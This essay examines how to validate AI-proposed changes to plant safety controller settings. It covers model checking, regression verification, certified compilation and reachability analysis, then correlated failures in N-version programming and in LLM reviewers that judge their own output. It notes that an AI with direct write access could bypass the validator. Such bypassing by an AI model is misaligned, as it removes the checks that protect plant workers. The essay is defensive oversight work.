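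The advantage shrinks when the validator must establish that no possible upset would make the proposed change unsafe. The vessel is still easy to check because a faster rise or a slower valve always makes the peak higher, so the validator only needs to test the fastest rise with the slowest valve. In a plant where several controllers react to each other, the worst case may be a moderate upset at an unlucky moment. The validator then has to search for that case, which can be as hard as the proposer's own search.

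Checking is also hard when nobody has established the numbers it depends on. If the pressure can rise at 0.20 bar per second rather than the assumed 0.15, a limit of 11.0 bar with the present filter gives a peak of 12.1 bar. The current limit of 10.0 bar would have been safe for a rise of up to 0.36 bar per second, so an error in the assumed rate may have done no harm for years. The AI could propose 11.0 bar without establishing whether 0.15 is right, but to find out, engineers may have to go back to the hazard study, the chemistry and the records of past upsets, which can take weeks.

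## What can each checking method prove?

The peak-pressure formula was enough to reject the double change to the vessel. It can't show whether a voting rule still works when a sensor is bypassed, or whether the controller runs the logic the engineers reviewed. Other methods can, but passing any one of them doesn't prove that the change is safe.

### Rule and range checks

A rule check compares the proposed configuration with conditions that people have written down. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, sort such checks into four layers. Syntactic checks confirm that a file has the right format. Semantic checks confirm that records agree with each other, for example that a valve on the piping diagram also appears in the instrument list. Physical checks cover mass and energy balances and equipment limits, and safety checks cover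 matters such as relief cases and separation distances. The article illustrates its proposed way of working with a hypothetical plant, so it gives no evidence of how many errors these checks catch.

In a safety configuration, semantic checks find errors that a range check misses. If someone assigns the distillation column's pressure to the reactor trip, every number in the configuration is still within its range. A rule that looks up the signal in the instrument list will catch the error, because the sensor is listed under the column. Another rule can compare the range stored in a pressure sensor with the scale in the controller. This would catch a technician re-ranging the sensor from 5 to 10 bar without updating the controller. Railways check signalling data in much the same way.

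A pass means only that the configuration breaks none of the listed rules, and the records those rules rely on can be wrong. If the instrument list wrongly assigns the column's sensor to the reactor, a configuration with the same error will pass a check against that list.

### Model checking a voting function

A model checker searches every reachable state of the control logic for one that violates a stated property. It needs the program, the property and any assumptions about the inputs.

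A model checker can do this search because a controller runs its program in repeated scans, each usually taking between 1 and 100 milliseconds. In each scan, the controller copies all its sensor readings into memory at once, runs the program on that frozen copy and sends the results to the outputs (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC-PLC+*). The checker can therefore treat the program as a single function that turns the current readings and stored values (such as timers) into outputs and new stored values. Unless the engineers add assumptions, the checker lets the readings take any value in any scan.

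Suppose the vessel has three pressure sensors, A, B and C, and trips when at least two of them vote for it. Technicians put a sensor on bypass when they calibrate it. In the current logic, a sensor on bypass counts as a vote to trip, so a high reading from either of the others is enough to stop the plant. This causes false trips during maintenance, so an AI proposes that a sensor on bypass should have no vote. The change affects one line:

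current: vote = high OR bypass

proposed: vote = high AND NOT bypass

The safety requirement is that while one sensor is on bypass, a fault in one of the others must not prevent a trip. For sensor A, this gives the following property: in every scan, if only A is on bypass and B or C reads at or above the trip limit, the function trips. As a formula:

G( (bypass_A ∧ ¬bypass_B ∧ ¬bypass_C ∧ (high_B ∨ high_C)) → trip )

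G stands for "in every scan", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". Two matching formulas cover bypasses of B and C.

The current logic satisfies the property. For the proposed logic, a model checker would return a counterexample, which in this case is a set of values that breaks the property in a single scan.

| Sensor | On bypass | Reads high | Vote in current logic | Vote in proposed logic |
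|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No | No |
| Result | | | 2 votes, trip | 1 vote, no trip |

In the plant, this could mean that a technician is calibrating A while the pressure is too high and C is stuck at a low reading. Only sensor B responds, and its vote isn't enough.

Model checking shows that the sensors can miss a demand during a bypass, but not how likely that is. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of failing to respond, the probability of a miss during a bypass is 0.01% with the current logic and about 2% with the proposed logic. A plant might still accept the higher figure for an hour while an operator watches the pressure. Someone would then have to decide to change the safety requirement, because model checking can't determine whether it should change.

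The property being checked has to describe the hazard, because a voting rule that is safe for one function can be unsafe for another. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (2013) describes safety computers in which three units vote. If one disagrees with the others, external logic shuts it down, and the remaining two must agree. Requiring agreement is cautious when commands could be dangerous, because one faulty unit can't issue a command alone. For a trip, the same two-out-of-two rule lets one faulty sensor prevent the protective action.

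*Reasoning with failures* (2020) describes a method that starts from a dangerous output of a safety system's program and works back, block by block, to the sensor failures that could cause it. For the vessel, the dangerous output is a missing trip. With A on bypass, the current logic fails to trip only if B and C both read too low, while the proposed logic fails to trip if either does. The method would reveal this weakness even if nobody had thought to write a property about bypasses.

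### State explosion and how tools reduce it

The voting function has six yes-or-no inputs and no memory, so a computer can try all 64 combinations. In the programs that Dantas and colleagues tested, a timer could hold any of 32,768 values. Adding one such timer to the voting function gives about 2 million combinations, and adding eight gives about 10³⁸. This growth is called state explosion.

Tools can reduce the work of checking in several ways. They can leave out code that cannot affect the property, such as the code for a status lamp. They can also replace a detailed value with a coarser one. Three sensors with 4,096 possible readings each have about 69 billion combinations, but the voting property depends only on whether each reading has reached the limit, which leaves eight. Tools can also write a logical formula that describes a violation and give it to a solver, a program that looks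 for values that make the formula true. If the solver proves that no such values exist, there is no violation.

Dantas and colleagues compared their solver-based tool with nuXmv, an older model checker, on four small programs. On programs without timers, the two were about equally fast. On a bottle-filling program with two timers, the new tool took 0.04 seconds and nuXmv took about 86. On a traffic-light program with eight timers, the new tool took 0.19 seconds, while nuXmv had not finished after two minutes. These are the developers' own timings of a research prototype, and the largest program had only 21 rungs (lines of a ladder diagram).

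Some tools follow the program for only a fixed number of scans. If a scan takes 100 milliseconds, a check of 100 scans covers the first ten seconds after start-up. Checking that a bypass expires after eight hours would take 288,000 scans, so this check could not find a mistake in the expiry.

A method called k-induction can prove a property for any number of scans. The tool first shows that the property holds in the first k scans. It then shows that whenever the property has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. For example, a program might add one to a counter only while the count is below 20. The count starts at 0, and a count of 20 or less cannot rise above 20 in one scan, so the count never exceeds 20, however long the controller runs. The second step can fail even when the property is true, because it also considers states that the program never reaches. Using a larger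 k or adding another proven invariant can help.

A pass can also be meaningless. An earlier version of the tool by Dantas and colleagues did not model the timers in one traffic-light program, so the timers' outputs stayed off and the orange light never came on. Every safety property held, but only because the model did almost nothing. Engineers can guard against this by also having the checker search for a run in which the safety function trips, since a pass has no value if no such run exists.

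A violation needs the same scrutiny. Dantas and colleagues checked a program that starts motor B after motor A, and proved that the two never run together. They also checked whether B runs only while A is running, and report a "real safety defect" because B can run while A is stopped. But if both properties held, B could never run. Although the counterexample is correct, the mistake seems to be in the second property, not the program.

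### PLCverif at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used its own tool, PLCverif, since 2019. According to *PLCverif* (2022), the tool automatically translates controller programs into mathematical models and simplifies those models to limit state explosion.

The best example for configuration changes is the system that protects people at CERN's SPS accelerator, which Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) describe in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*. The controllers for the accelerator's 16 access zones run the same program, but each has its own configuration, which lists its zone's doors and emergency handles. The engineers left the configuration unspecified during checking, so the model checker had to cover every possible one.

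PLCverif checked whether the program correctly decides that a group of doors and handles is safe. It proved 16 versions of this property in 41 seconds, although the inputs and settings had about 2¹⁸⁴⁶ possible combinations. Engineers can therefore edit the list of doors without repeating the proof, as long as the program stays the same. But the property only covers doors that the configuration lists as installed. If someone leaves a real door off the list, the property still holds, and the program may report the group as safe while that door is open. Finding this error requires a rule check that compares the configuration with a list of the actual doors.

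The number of combinations does not reliably predict how hard a check will be. Another function had only about 2³⁰⁵ combinations, but checking a single property took 93 seconds. That check found a violation caused by a variable missing from the documentation. A second check found a bug in the conditions for releasing an access key, and the engineers corrected it before the system went into service. Fernández and colleagues also encountered state explosion in other functions with many more inputs and settings.

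*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the verification of a complete program that keeps people away from the beam at GSI, a German accelerator centre. The program used ready-made blocks whose code the manufacturer, Siemens, keeps hidden. The verification team wrote its own version of each block from the manual and compared its behaviour with the original's in Siemens's simulator. For one block, this took about 100 lines of code and six simulated sequences of 25 scans. The team then proved that its version matched the original in those sequences. The proof for the whole program assumes that the team's versions also match the originals in all other sequences, which nobody can check without the hidden code.

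Across CERN's projects, incomplete requirements were the most common type of discrepancy, ahead of program bugs. For example, the requirements might specify that an output turns on when one signal arrives and off when another does, with no rule for when both arrive together. A validator that uses model checking would have to send such cases to a person, because correcting the program wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

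### Comparing the new logic with the old

Few plants have a complete list of the properties their control logic must satisfy. Regression verification doesn't need one, because it uses the old program as the specification for the new one. In *Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software*, Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues (2015) put both versions into one model, give them the same readings and use a model checker to search for any difference in their outputs. Unlike a test, this search covers every possible sequence of readings.

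*Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always produce the same results. Beckert and colleagues avoid this limit in theory because controller variables have a finite range of values and the loops must finish within a scan. In practice, the checker may still run out of time or memory.

Requiring full agreement would also reject every intended change. Conditional equivalence avoids this by requiring both versions to give the same outputs only when a stated condition holds. For the AI's change to the voting logic, the condition is that no sensor is on bypass. Both versions of the line then reduce to "vote = high", so the proof succeeds. The reviewer knows that the change has no effect in normal operation and can concentrate on maintenance.

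If the AI raises the vessel's trip limit from 10.0 to 11.0 bar, the old and new versions should agree on every history in which the filtered reading never falls between those values. A counterexample would show that the proposal also changes something else, perhaps a timer the AI didn't mention.

*Relational Test Tables* (2019) combines this comparison with a check of the intended change. In a demonstration plant that stamps workpieces, the new program fetches the next workpiece while the stamp is working. The tool proved in 5.66 seconds that the new program did this correctly and otherwise behaved like the old one. The experimenters had shortened the timers to make the check easier, so the proof does not directly cover the original delays.

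Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*, check that a new program can still do everything the old one could. The new program may also do more, and someone still has to check what it adds. On 80 programs from an open library, their tool was almost four times as fast as an earlier one.

All these comparisons can raise false alarms if they allow readings that the plant cannot produce. Beckert and colleagues give the example of a crane in two positions at once, and exclude such cases with assumptions or a small model of the equipment. Suppose the vessel's function tripped only after the pressure had stayed high for two seconds without a break. If the readings are unrestricted, a checker could produce a counterexample in which the pressure repeatedly jumps to 12.5 bar for 1.9 seconds and drops again, without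 ever causing a trip. Assuming that the pressure rises by at most 0.15 bar per second rules this out, because the pressure can then exceed the limit by at most 0.3 bar in two seconds. But if the real pressure can rise faster than assumed, the check may miss a real danger.

A new program that agrees with the old one can keep its mistakes. If the old limit was 40.0 bar, a new version with the same limit will pass, even if that limit is wrong. Beckert and colleagues also leave execution time out of their proof and rely on other methods to ensure that each scan finishes in time.

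### From reviewed logic to running code

Engineers usually review diagrams or readable code, but the controller runs machine code. A translation error could make the controller behave wrongly even if the version they reviewed is correct. Translation validation checks each translation against its source. Certified compilation uses a compiler mathematically proven to preserve the program's meaning.

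*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a system that uses both. TELEPERM XS, made by the French company Framatome, runs reactor protection in nuclear power plants. Its engineers draw diagrams from a library of more than 100 function blocks, such as adders, switches and controllers. A generator turns the diagrams into C code, and a compiler turns that code into machine code.

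A separate program, the verifier, reads both the diagrams and the generated C before compilation. It checks that the blocks in the code and the diagrams match one to one, with the same settings, and that the inputs, outputs, network messages and connections between blocks match too. It also checks the order of the blocks, because each block must run after the ones that supply its inputs. If a comparison with the trip limit ran before the filter, it would use the filtered value from the previous scan, and the trip would act one scan late.

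The verifier accepts any order in which each source block runs before its destination, since blocks that don't depend on each other can run in either order. It treats delay blocks differently because part of their output belongs to the next scan.

The second step uses CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof. Another program, the Rocq Prover, checks this proof each time engineers build CompCert. The proof covers CompCert's transformations of the C code, but some parts of the compiler are unproven. One of these was the code that copies blocks of data, which appears often in TELEPERM XS programs. Berard and Kreckel replaced most of this copying code with a proven version. The only part of it still unproven is a simple step that converts each elementary copy into instructions. On 82 processors, the routines that bring in input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as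 fast when the signals were also put in a better order. Framatome still has some practical and administrative work left before it can use the new version in its product.

The result still depends on several assumptions. CompCert's proof doesn't cover the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, although other projects have tools to check the linker's output. The verifier checks how the code uses the library blocks, but the blocks' internal correctness depends on their earlier qualification. The verifier itself has no proof like CompCert's. Framatome requires the verifier and the code generator to have no source code in common, to reduce the risk that they share a fault. Both authors work for Framatome, but they state that their method doesn't replace testing the complete system.

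If the toolchain works as described, it rules out some of the errors that would matter in a plant. The verifier will reject generated code with a trip limit of 40.0 bar if the diagram has 4.00, but it will accept that code if the diagram has the same wrong limit. The toolchain also makes model checking more useful. Engineers usually apply model checking to the diagrams, and a property proven there carries over to the machine code only if the translation preserves it.

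Many controllers have a simpler safeguard. Rockwell Automation's *Qualification and Verification* tells engineers who download a project with an imported safety instruction to compare the instruction's signatures and time stamp with the values they recorded before exporting it. A match shows that the instruction arrived unchanged, but not that a compiler translated it correctly.

### Regression tests on an emulator or controller

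A regression test runs the changed program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It can run on an emulator, which imitates the controller on an ordinary computer, or on the controller itself.

Triconex Safety Validator, sold by Schneider Electric, is an existing product of this kind. The company describes it as a certified application that tests the logic of a Tricon safety controller and documents the results automatically. Users create their own test cases and run them on an emulator or the controller, either for a new project or to revalidate a system at intervals. These details come from the vendor's own undated description, which includes no figures on how many errors the product finds. Despite its name, the product does not decide whether to accept a proposed change.

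Tests can cover a small function completely. Testing all 64 input combinations of the voting function takes about eleven minutes at ten seconds each. But if the function has timers, the order of the inputs also matters, and there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of ten scans. Engineers therefore test selected cases, such as readings just below and just above the limit, and a pass shows only that the function works in those cases.

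The double change to the vessel shows why the rate used in a test matters. Suppose a test raises the signal at 0.01 bar per second, and the function passes if it trips within 0.1 bar of the 11.0 bar limit. With the 5-second filter, the filtered signal lags the actual signal by 0.05 bar, so the function trips at 11.05 bar and passes. In the worst upset, the pressure rises at 0.15 bar per second and the lag grows to 0.75 bar. The function then trips at 11.75 bar, which is too late to keep the pressure below 12.0 bar. A test at 0.15 bar per second would reveal this failure.

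An authorised change will make some old tests fail. After the limit rises to 11.0 bar, a test that expects a trip at 10.0 bar must change. The new expected value should come from the revised specification, not from the controller's output.

An emulator lets engineers find many mistakes before they touch the plant, but its timing may differ from the real controller's, and it leaves out the input cards. A test on the real controller covers both if it sends the signals through the input cards. Only a test that includes the valve can show whether the valve closes in time.

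### Simulation and reachability analysis

A digital twin adds the physical process, so engineers can see how the pressure responds to the controller. Some simulations can use the controller's own program. Berard and Kreckel report that the C code from TELEPERM XS can run with commercial power plant simulators.

A passed simulation means the model stayed within its limits for one starting state, one disturbance and one fixed period. More runs cover more cases, but they can easily miss the worst one. Suppose the rate of pressure rise, the valve's closing time and the sensor error each vary independently and evenly over a range. The chance that a random run has all three in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand. The chance that 100 runs include at least one such case is only about 10%.

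Reachability analysis calculates a range that contains every state the plant could reach under a list of disturbances. Take the vessel with a trip limit of 11.0 bar and the 1-second filter. Assume that the pressure rises at up to 0.15 bar per second, the sensor reads up to 0.05 bar too low, the logic takes up to 0.5 seconds and the valve takes between 3 and 4.5 seconds to close. The analysis follows the highest possible pressure step by step:

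- when the filtered signal reaches the limit: 11.0 + 0.05 + 0.15 × 1 = 11.20 bar
- when the logic has run: 11.20 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 11.275 bar
- when the valve has closed: 11.275 + 0.15 × 4.5 = 11.95 bar

This covers every combination of values within those ranges, including those nobody simulated. If closing the valve stops the rise, the bound also holds for as long as the valve stays closed. But if the valve could take 5 seconds to close, the bound would be 12.025 bar, and the analysis could no longer prove the change is safe.

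In more complicated plants, the calculated range is usually wider than what can really happen. Suppose the feed raises the pressure by up to 0.15 bar per second, but a vent always releases as much as the feed adds, so the pressure stays constant. A simple analysis that treats the two flows as independent would give a possible pressure change of up to 1.5 bar in either direction after ten seconds, and might reject a safe setting. More precise methods track the relationship between the flows but need more computation, which becomes a problem as the number of variables grows.

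A failed reachability analysis can therefore be a false alarm, whereas a failed simulation shows a specific case in which the model exceeds its limit. Engineers can first use simulation to look for such a case, then use reachability analysis to rule out any that simulation missed. Both methods depend on the plant model, and the reachability proof covers only the listed disturbances. If an unlisted heater fault could raise the pressure at 0.5 bar per second, the bound of 11.95 bar would not apply.

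### Matching the method to the change

The methods in this table can determine whether a change meets its stated requirement, if the information in the last column is correct. In every case, engineers still have to read back the loaded configuration and test the installed function.

| Change | Methods that can settle it | Information they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Trip limit | Range check, then reachability analysis or a peak-pressure formula | Fastest pressure rise, valve closing time, highest safe pressure |
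| Filter or delay | Reachability analysis, then a test at the fastest expected rise | The same, and the actual scan time |
| Voting rule | Model checking, with a separate calculation of failure probability | Safety properties, sensor failure rates, common causes of failure |
| Signal assignment | Rule check against the instrument list, then a test from the sensor itself | An accurate instrument list |
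| Sensor range | Rule check of the sensor's range against the controller's scale, then a test with a known pressure | Settings read from the sensor |
| Bypass logic | Model checking, including sensor faults during a bypass | Permitted number and duration of bypasses |
| Rewritten logic that should behave as before | Regression verification | Old logic that was correct |
| New or changed protective logic | Model checking for the new behaviour, regression verification for the rest | A complete set of safety properties |
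| New code generator or compiler | Translation validation or certified compilation | Correct library blocks and linker |
| New controller firmware | No method here settles it alone; regression tests on the controller cover the chosen cases | The maker's evidence for the new version |

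## What makes a validator independent?

Every method of checking a change depends on outside information, such as a valve's closing time or a list of safety properties. If the proposer and the validator rely on the same wrong information, the validator will approve changes it should have stopped. A validator is therefore more independent when it shares fewer causes of failure with the proposer.

### What a shared blind spot costs

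Suppose 2% of an AI's proposals are unsafe and the validator misses 1% of those. The share of all proposals that are both unsafe and approved is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

If 2% of an AI's proposals are unsafe and the validator misses 1% of those, it approves 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% of all proposals in error, or 2 in every 10,000. The 1% has to be measured on unsafe proposals that this AI really makes. If a plant measures it with mistakes that its engineers invented, the figure may be far too low, because the validator may also be bad at finding the kinds of mistakes that the AI makes. If this raises the miss rate to 30%, the result is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000, which is thirty times as many.

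Adding a second validator with the same blind spot hardly helps. Suppose about 59 of the 200 unsafe proposals in 10,000 fall in the blind spot, where the first validator misses everything, and it misses 1% of the other 141. It would then approve about 60 unsafe proposals. Adding a second validator of the same kind would reduce that number to about 59, while adding one that missed 1% everywhere, including in the blind spot, would reduce it to fewer than one.

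### Five kinds of independence

Five kinds of separation remove different common causes. The examples use the vessel whose pressure must stay below 12.0 bar.

| What is separate | A failure it prevents | A failure it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Method: the AI reasons in text, the validator uses the peak-pressure formula | The AI overlooks that a higher limit and a slower filter add up | Both assume 4 seconds for a valve that now takes 6 |
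| Data and specification: the validator has its own sources for both | The AI claims that the valve closes in 1 second | The hazard assessment underestimates how fast the pressure can rise |
| Development team: different people write the two programs | One programmer's wrong unit conversion ends up in both | Two programmers overlook the same awkward case |
| Computer and access rights: the AI cannot write to the validator or the controller | The AI, or an intruder using its account, edits the validator's rules | The rules were wrong from the start |
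| Organisation: the validator's owners do not report to the production manager | A manager widens the permitted range to avoid lost production | An outside assessor trusts the same wrong valve record |

Shared data is easy to overlook because the results can look independent. Wang and colleagues give the example of two simulation reports based on the same faulty mesh, the grid of small cells that a program divides a part into. Even if different agents wrote the reports, both depend on the same mistake.

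IEC 61508 uses the SIL to set how organisationally independent an assessor must be. An assessor can therefore meet this requirement even if the software that prepared the evidence shares all its data with the proposer.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

The best evidence on separate development teams comes from N-version programming, where several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the majority result is used as the output. Much of the technique's appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs.

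*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program was a simple anti-missile system that used radar data and 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any textbook but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out common faults.

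The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Shared teaching is also an unlikely explanation, because programs from both universities failed on the same cases.

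Some of the faults were misconceptions. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those possibilities. This caused one program to fail in 231 cases and another in 37, and all 37 were among the 231. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's precision was limited. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment revealed its ambiguities.

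They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Suppose all programmers get the same 99% of cases right, and each has a separate 10% chance of getting any of the remaining 1% wrong. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all cases. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one case in a million. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

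### The dispute and later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programs casual classroom work, the tests too few and the problem too small. They also reported that in their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

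Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been harder. They found no sign that the later UCLA study had tested whether failures coincided. Counting identical faults does not show this, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The counts are also less reassuring than they look, because tests after acceptance found five more faults in the UCLA programs, including an identical pair. Five faults are a tiny sample, but they fit the idea that shared faults are the ones that survive testing.

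A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities did more to settle the matter. In its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the research group, which included one of the critics, also concluded that the failures were not independent.

Voting still helped in both experiments. Using three programs instead of one cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004 in the 1986 experiment and from 0.006 to 0.0002 in NASA's. If the 1986 programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001.

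How strongly failures are correlated in general is less clear. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the question "a debatable topic", and Lyu had been one of the critics. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that two validators both miss fewer than one in a million unsafe proposals would take about three million unsafe test proposals, as many as it would take to show the same failure rate for a single system.

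*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and test code. The 69 attempts covered five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents made the same mistake in geometry, using the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

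Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, partly by outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority of their programs were wrong on the same inputs. Using different programming languages did not reliably prevent shared failures, since many pairs of programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same cases.

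Separate teams are therefore worth having, but a plant should not multiply the failure rates of their software to estimate how often both will fail. It also needs to know how the teams worked. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) bases a safety demonstration on evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff, and states that its positions also apply to AI. For a validator, evidence about the process could include whether both teams used the same code libraries, reference documents or AI coding assistant.

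Two programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson mention a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. A plant could use two validators the same way, accepting a change only if both accept it and otherwise keeping the existing configuration. This would reject more good changes, and it would not catch a mistake that both validators make.

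### When a language model reviews itself

An easy way to build a validator is to give the proposal to another instance of the same language model and ask it to look for mistakes. The two instances have the same training and weights, so the conversation is almost the only difference between them.

Models are often too lenient with their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers, including their own, to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easily judges accepted each model's errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar weakness on difficult mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at detecting errors in its own answers.

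A second review may find more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a more recent model from another company found 56.7%. The improvement may reflect the second model's ability rather than its independence, because two reviews by the second model alone were not significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song worked alone and excluded some records of doubtful origin, so the result needs repeating. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, which suggests that a miss rate of 30% is not extreme for reviews by language models.

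Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. Models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

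A vote does not remove such errors. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in programs that twelve models wrote for 224 tasks. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures, and only 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size. This is worrying for safety functions, which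 exist to handle conditions at the edge of what a plant can tolerate.

A more encouraging result comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which compared three leading models as judges of other AI systems' work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is consistent with the 60% figure, which counts only questions that both models got wrong. Two models can have few wrong answers on the same questions and still give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

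Some pairs of models also share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them was wrong. Across four pairs, the rate ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. A plant that wants to use one model to check another should therefore measure this rate for that pair on realistic proposals.

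The measurement should be repeated whenever either model changes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that a fixed verifier misses a larger share of errors as the model it checks improves, because a stronger model's remaining errors are subtler. A better proposer could therefore make fewer unsafe proposals, but the validator could miss a larger share of them.

Even a second instance of the same model can help if it brings in new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes part of the benefit to checking a specific claim by looking up a source or recalculating a value, and warns that shared blind spots remain for claims nobody examines. A second instance that fetches the vessel's valve test may discover that closing now takes 6 seconds, which it could not learn by only rereading the justification for the new limit. Schweidtmann and Demeyer would treat any reviewing agent's output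 as evidence for a human reviewer, not as verification. None of these experiments used plant safety configurations, so their percentages indicate the kind of problem to expect but not its size.

### Its own data and its own access path

A validator can repeat the AI's error if both read the same wrong source, even one that the AI cannot edit. Suppose both take the valve's closing time from the plant's data archive, where someone has copied last year's 4 seconds into this year's entry. Both will find the limit of 11.0 bar safe. If the validator instead takes the time from the valve's position-switch signals, recorded during the latest test, it gets 6 seconds and rejects the change.

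The validator should therefore read the current settings from the safety controller, and the highest safe pressure from the approved hazard assessment. For pressure readings, it can use a sensor that the AI does not use. These sources can be wrong too, but a disagreement with the AI's data gives an engineer something to investigate. No such disagreement can appear if both programs read the same archive.

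A validator's independence depends on access as much as on data. If the AI can load settings into the controller directly, it can bypass the validator. The AI's account should only be able to submit requests, and the people who maintain the validator's rules should use accounts that the AI and its administrators cannot access. In the 2017 attack known as Triton, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its safety controllers through an engineering workstation and loaded their own code into them. If the AI and the validator run on the same workstation, anyone who takes it over controls both.

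Approvals also need their own route to the controller, as in the ITER design. A physical key switch adds a barrier that no software can remove, as long as staff turn it back after each change.

### The human approver as another safeguard

A person who approves changes will also miss some unsafe ones. HSE's estimate that operators typically fail 1 time in 10 gives a rough idea of how many. At that rate, an approver would reduce the unsafe changes that get past the validator from 60 per 10,000 to 6. This only works if the approver can see something the validator could not, because an approver who reads only the validator's report will find nothing wrong with any of the 60.

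Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other available information, makes this problem worse. Laboratory experiments, many of them with simulated flying tasks, found two typical errors. People overlooked problems that the aid failed to report, even when a working instrument showed them. They also followed wrong advice that other instruments contradicted. A validator's "accept" could easily have the same effect on an engineer reviewing a trip limit, even with the valve record on the screen, although the experiments did not involve such reviews.

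A better validator gives the approver less practice at spotting unsafe proposals. With the original miss rate of 1%, and assuming that the validator accepts every safe proposal, only about one in 4,900 accepted proposals is unsafe. An approver who reviewed 20 accepted proposals a day would see an unsafe one roughly every 245 working days. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right for about a year at a time, and neither they nor their manager would have any reason to suspect a problem.

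Having more changes to review also leaves less time for each one. An approver who reviews twenty changes in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, which may be enough to look up a valve test and redo a short calculation. With a hundred changes, the approver has less than five minutes for each and can do little more than read the summary. A plant can limit how many changes one person reviews in a day and let the less urgent ones wait.

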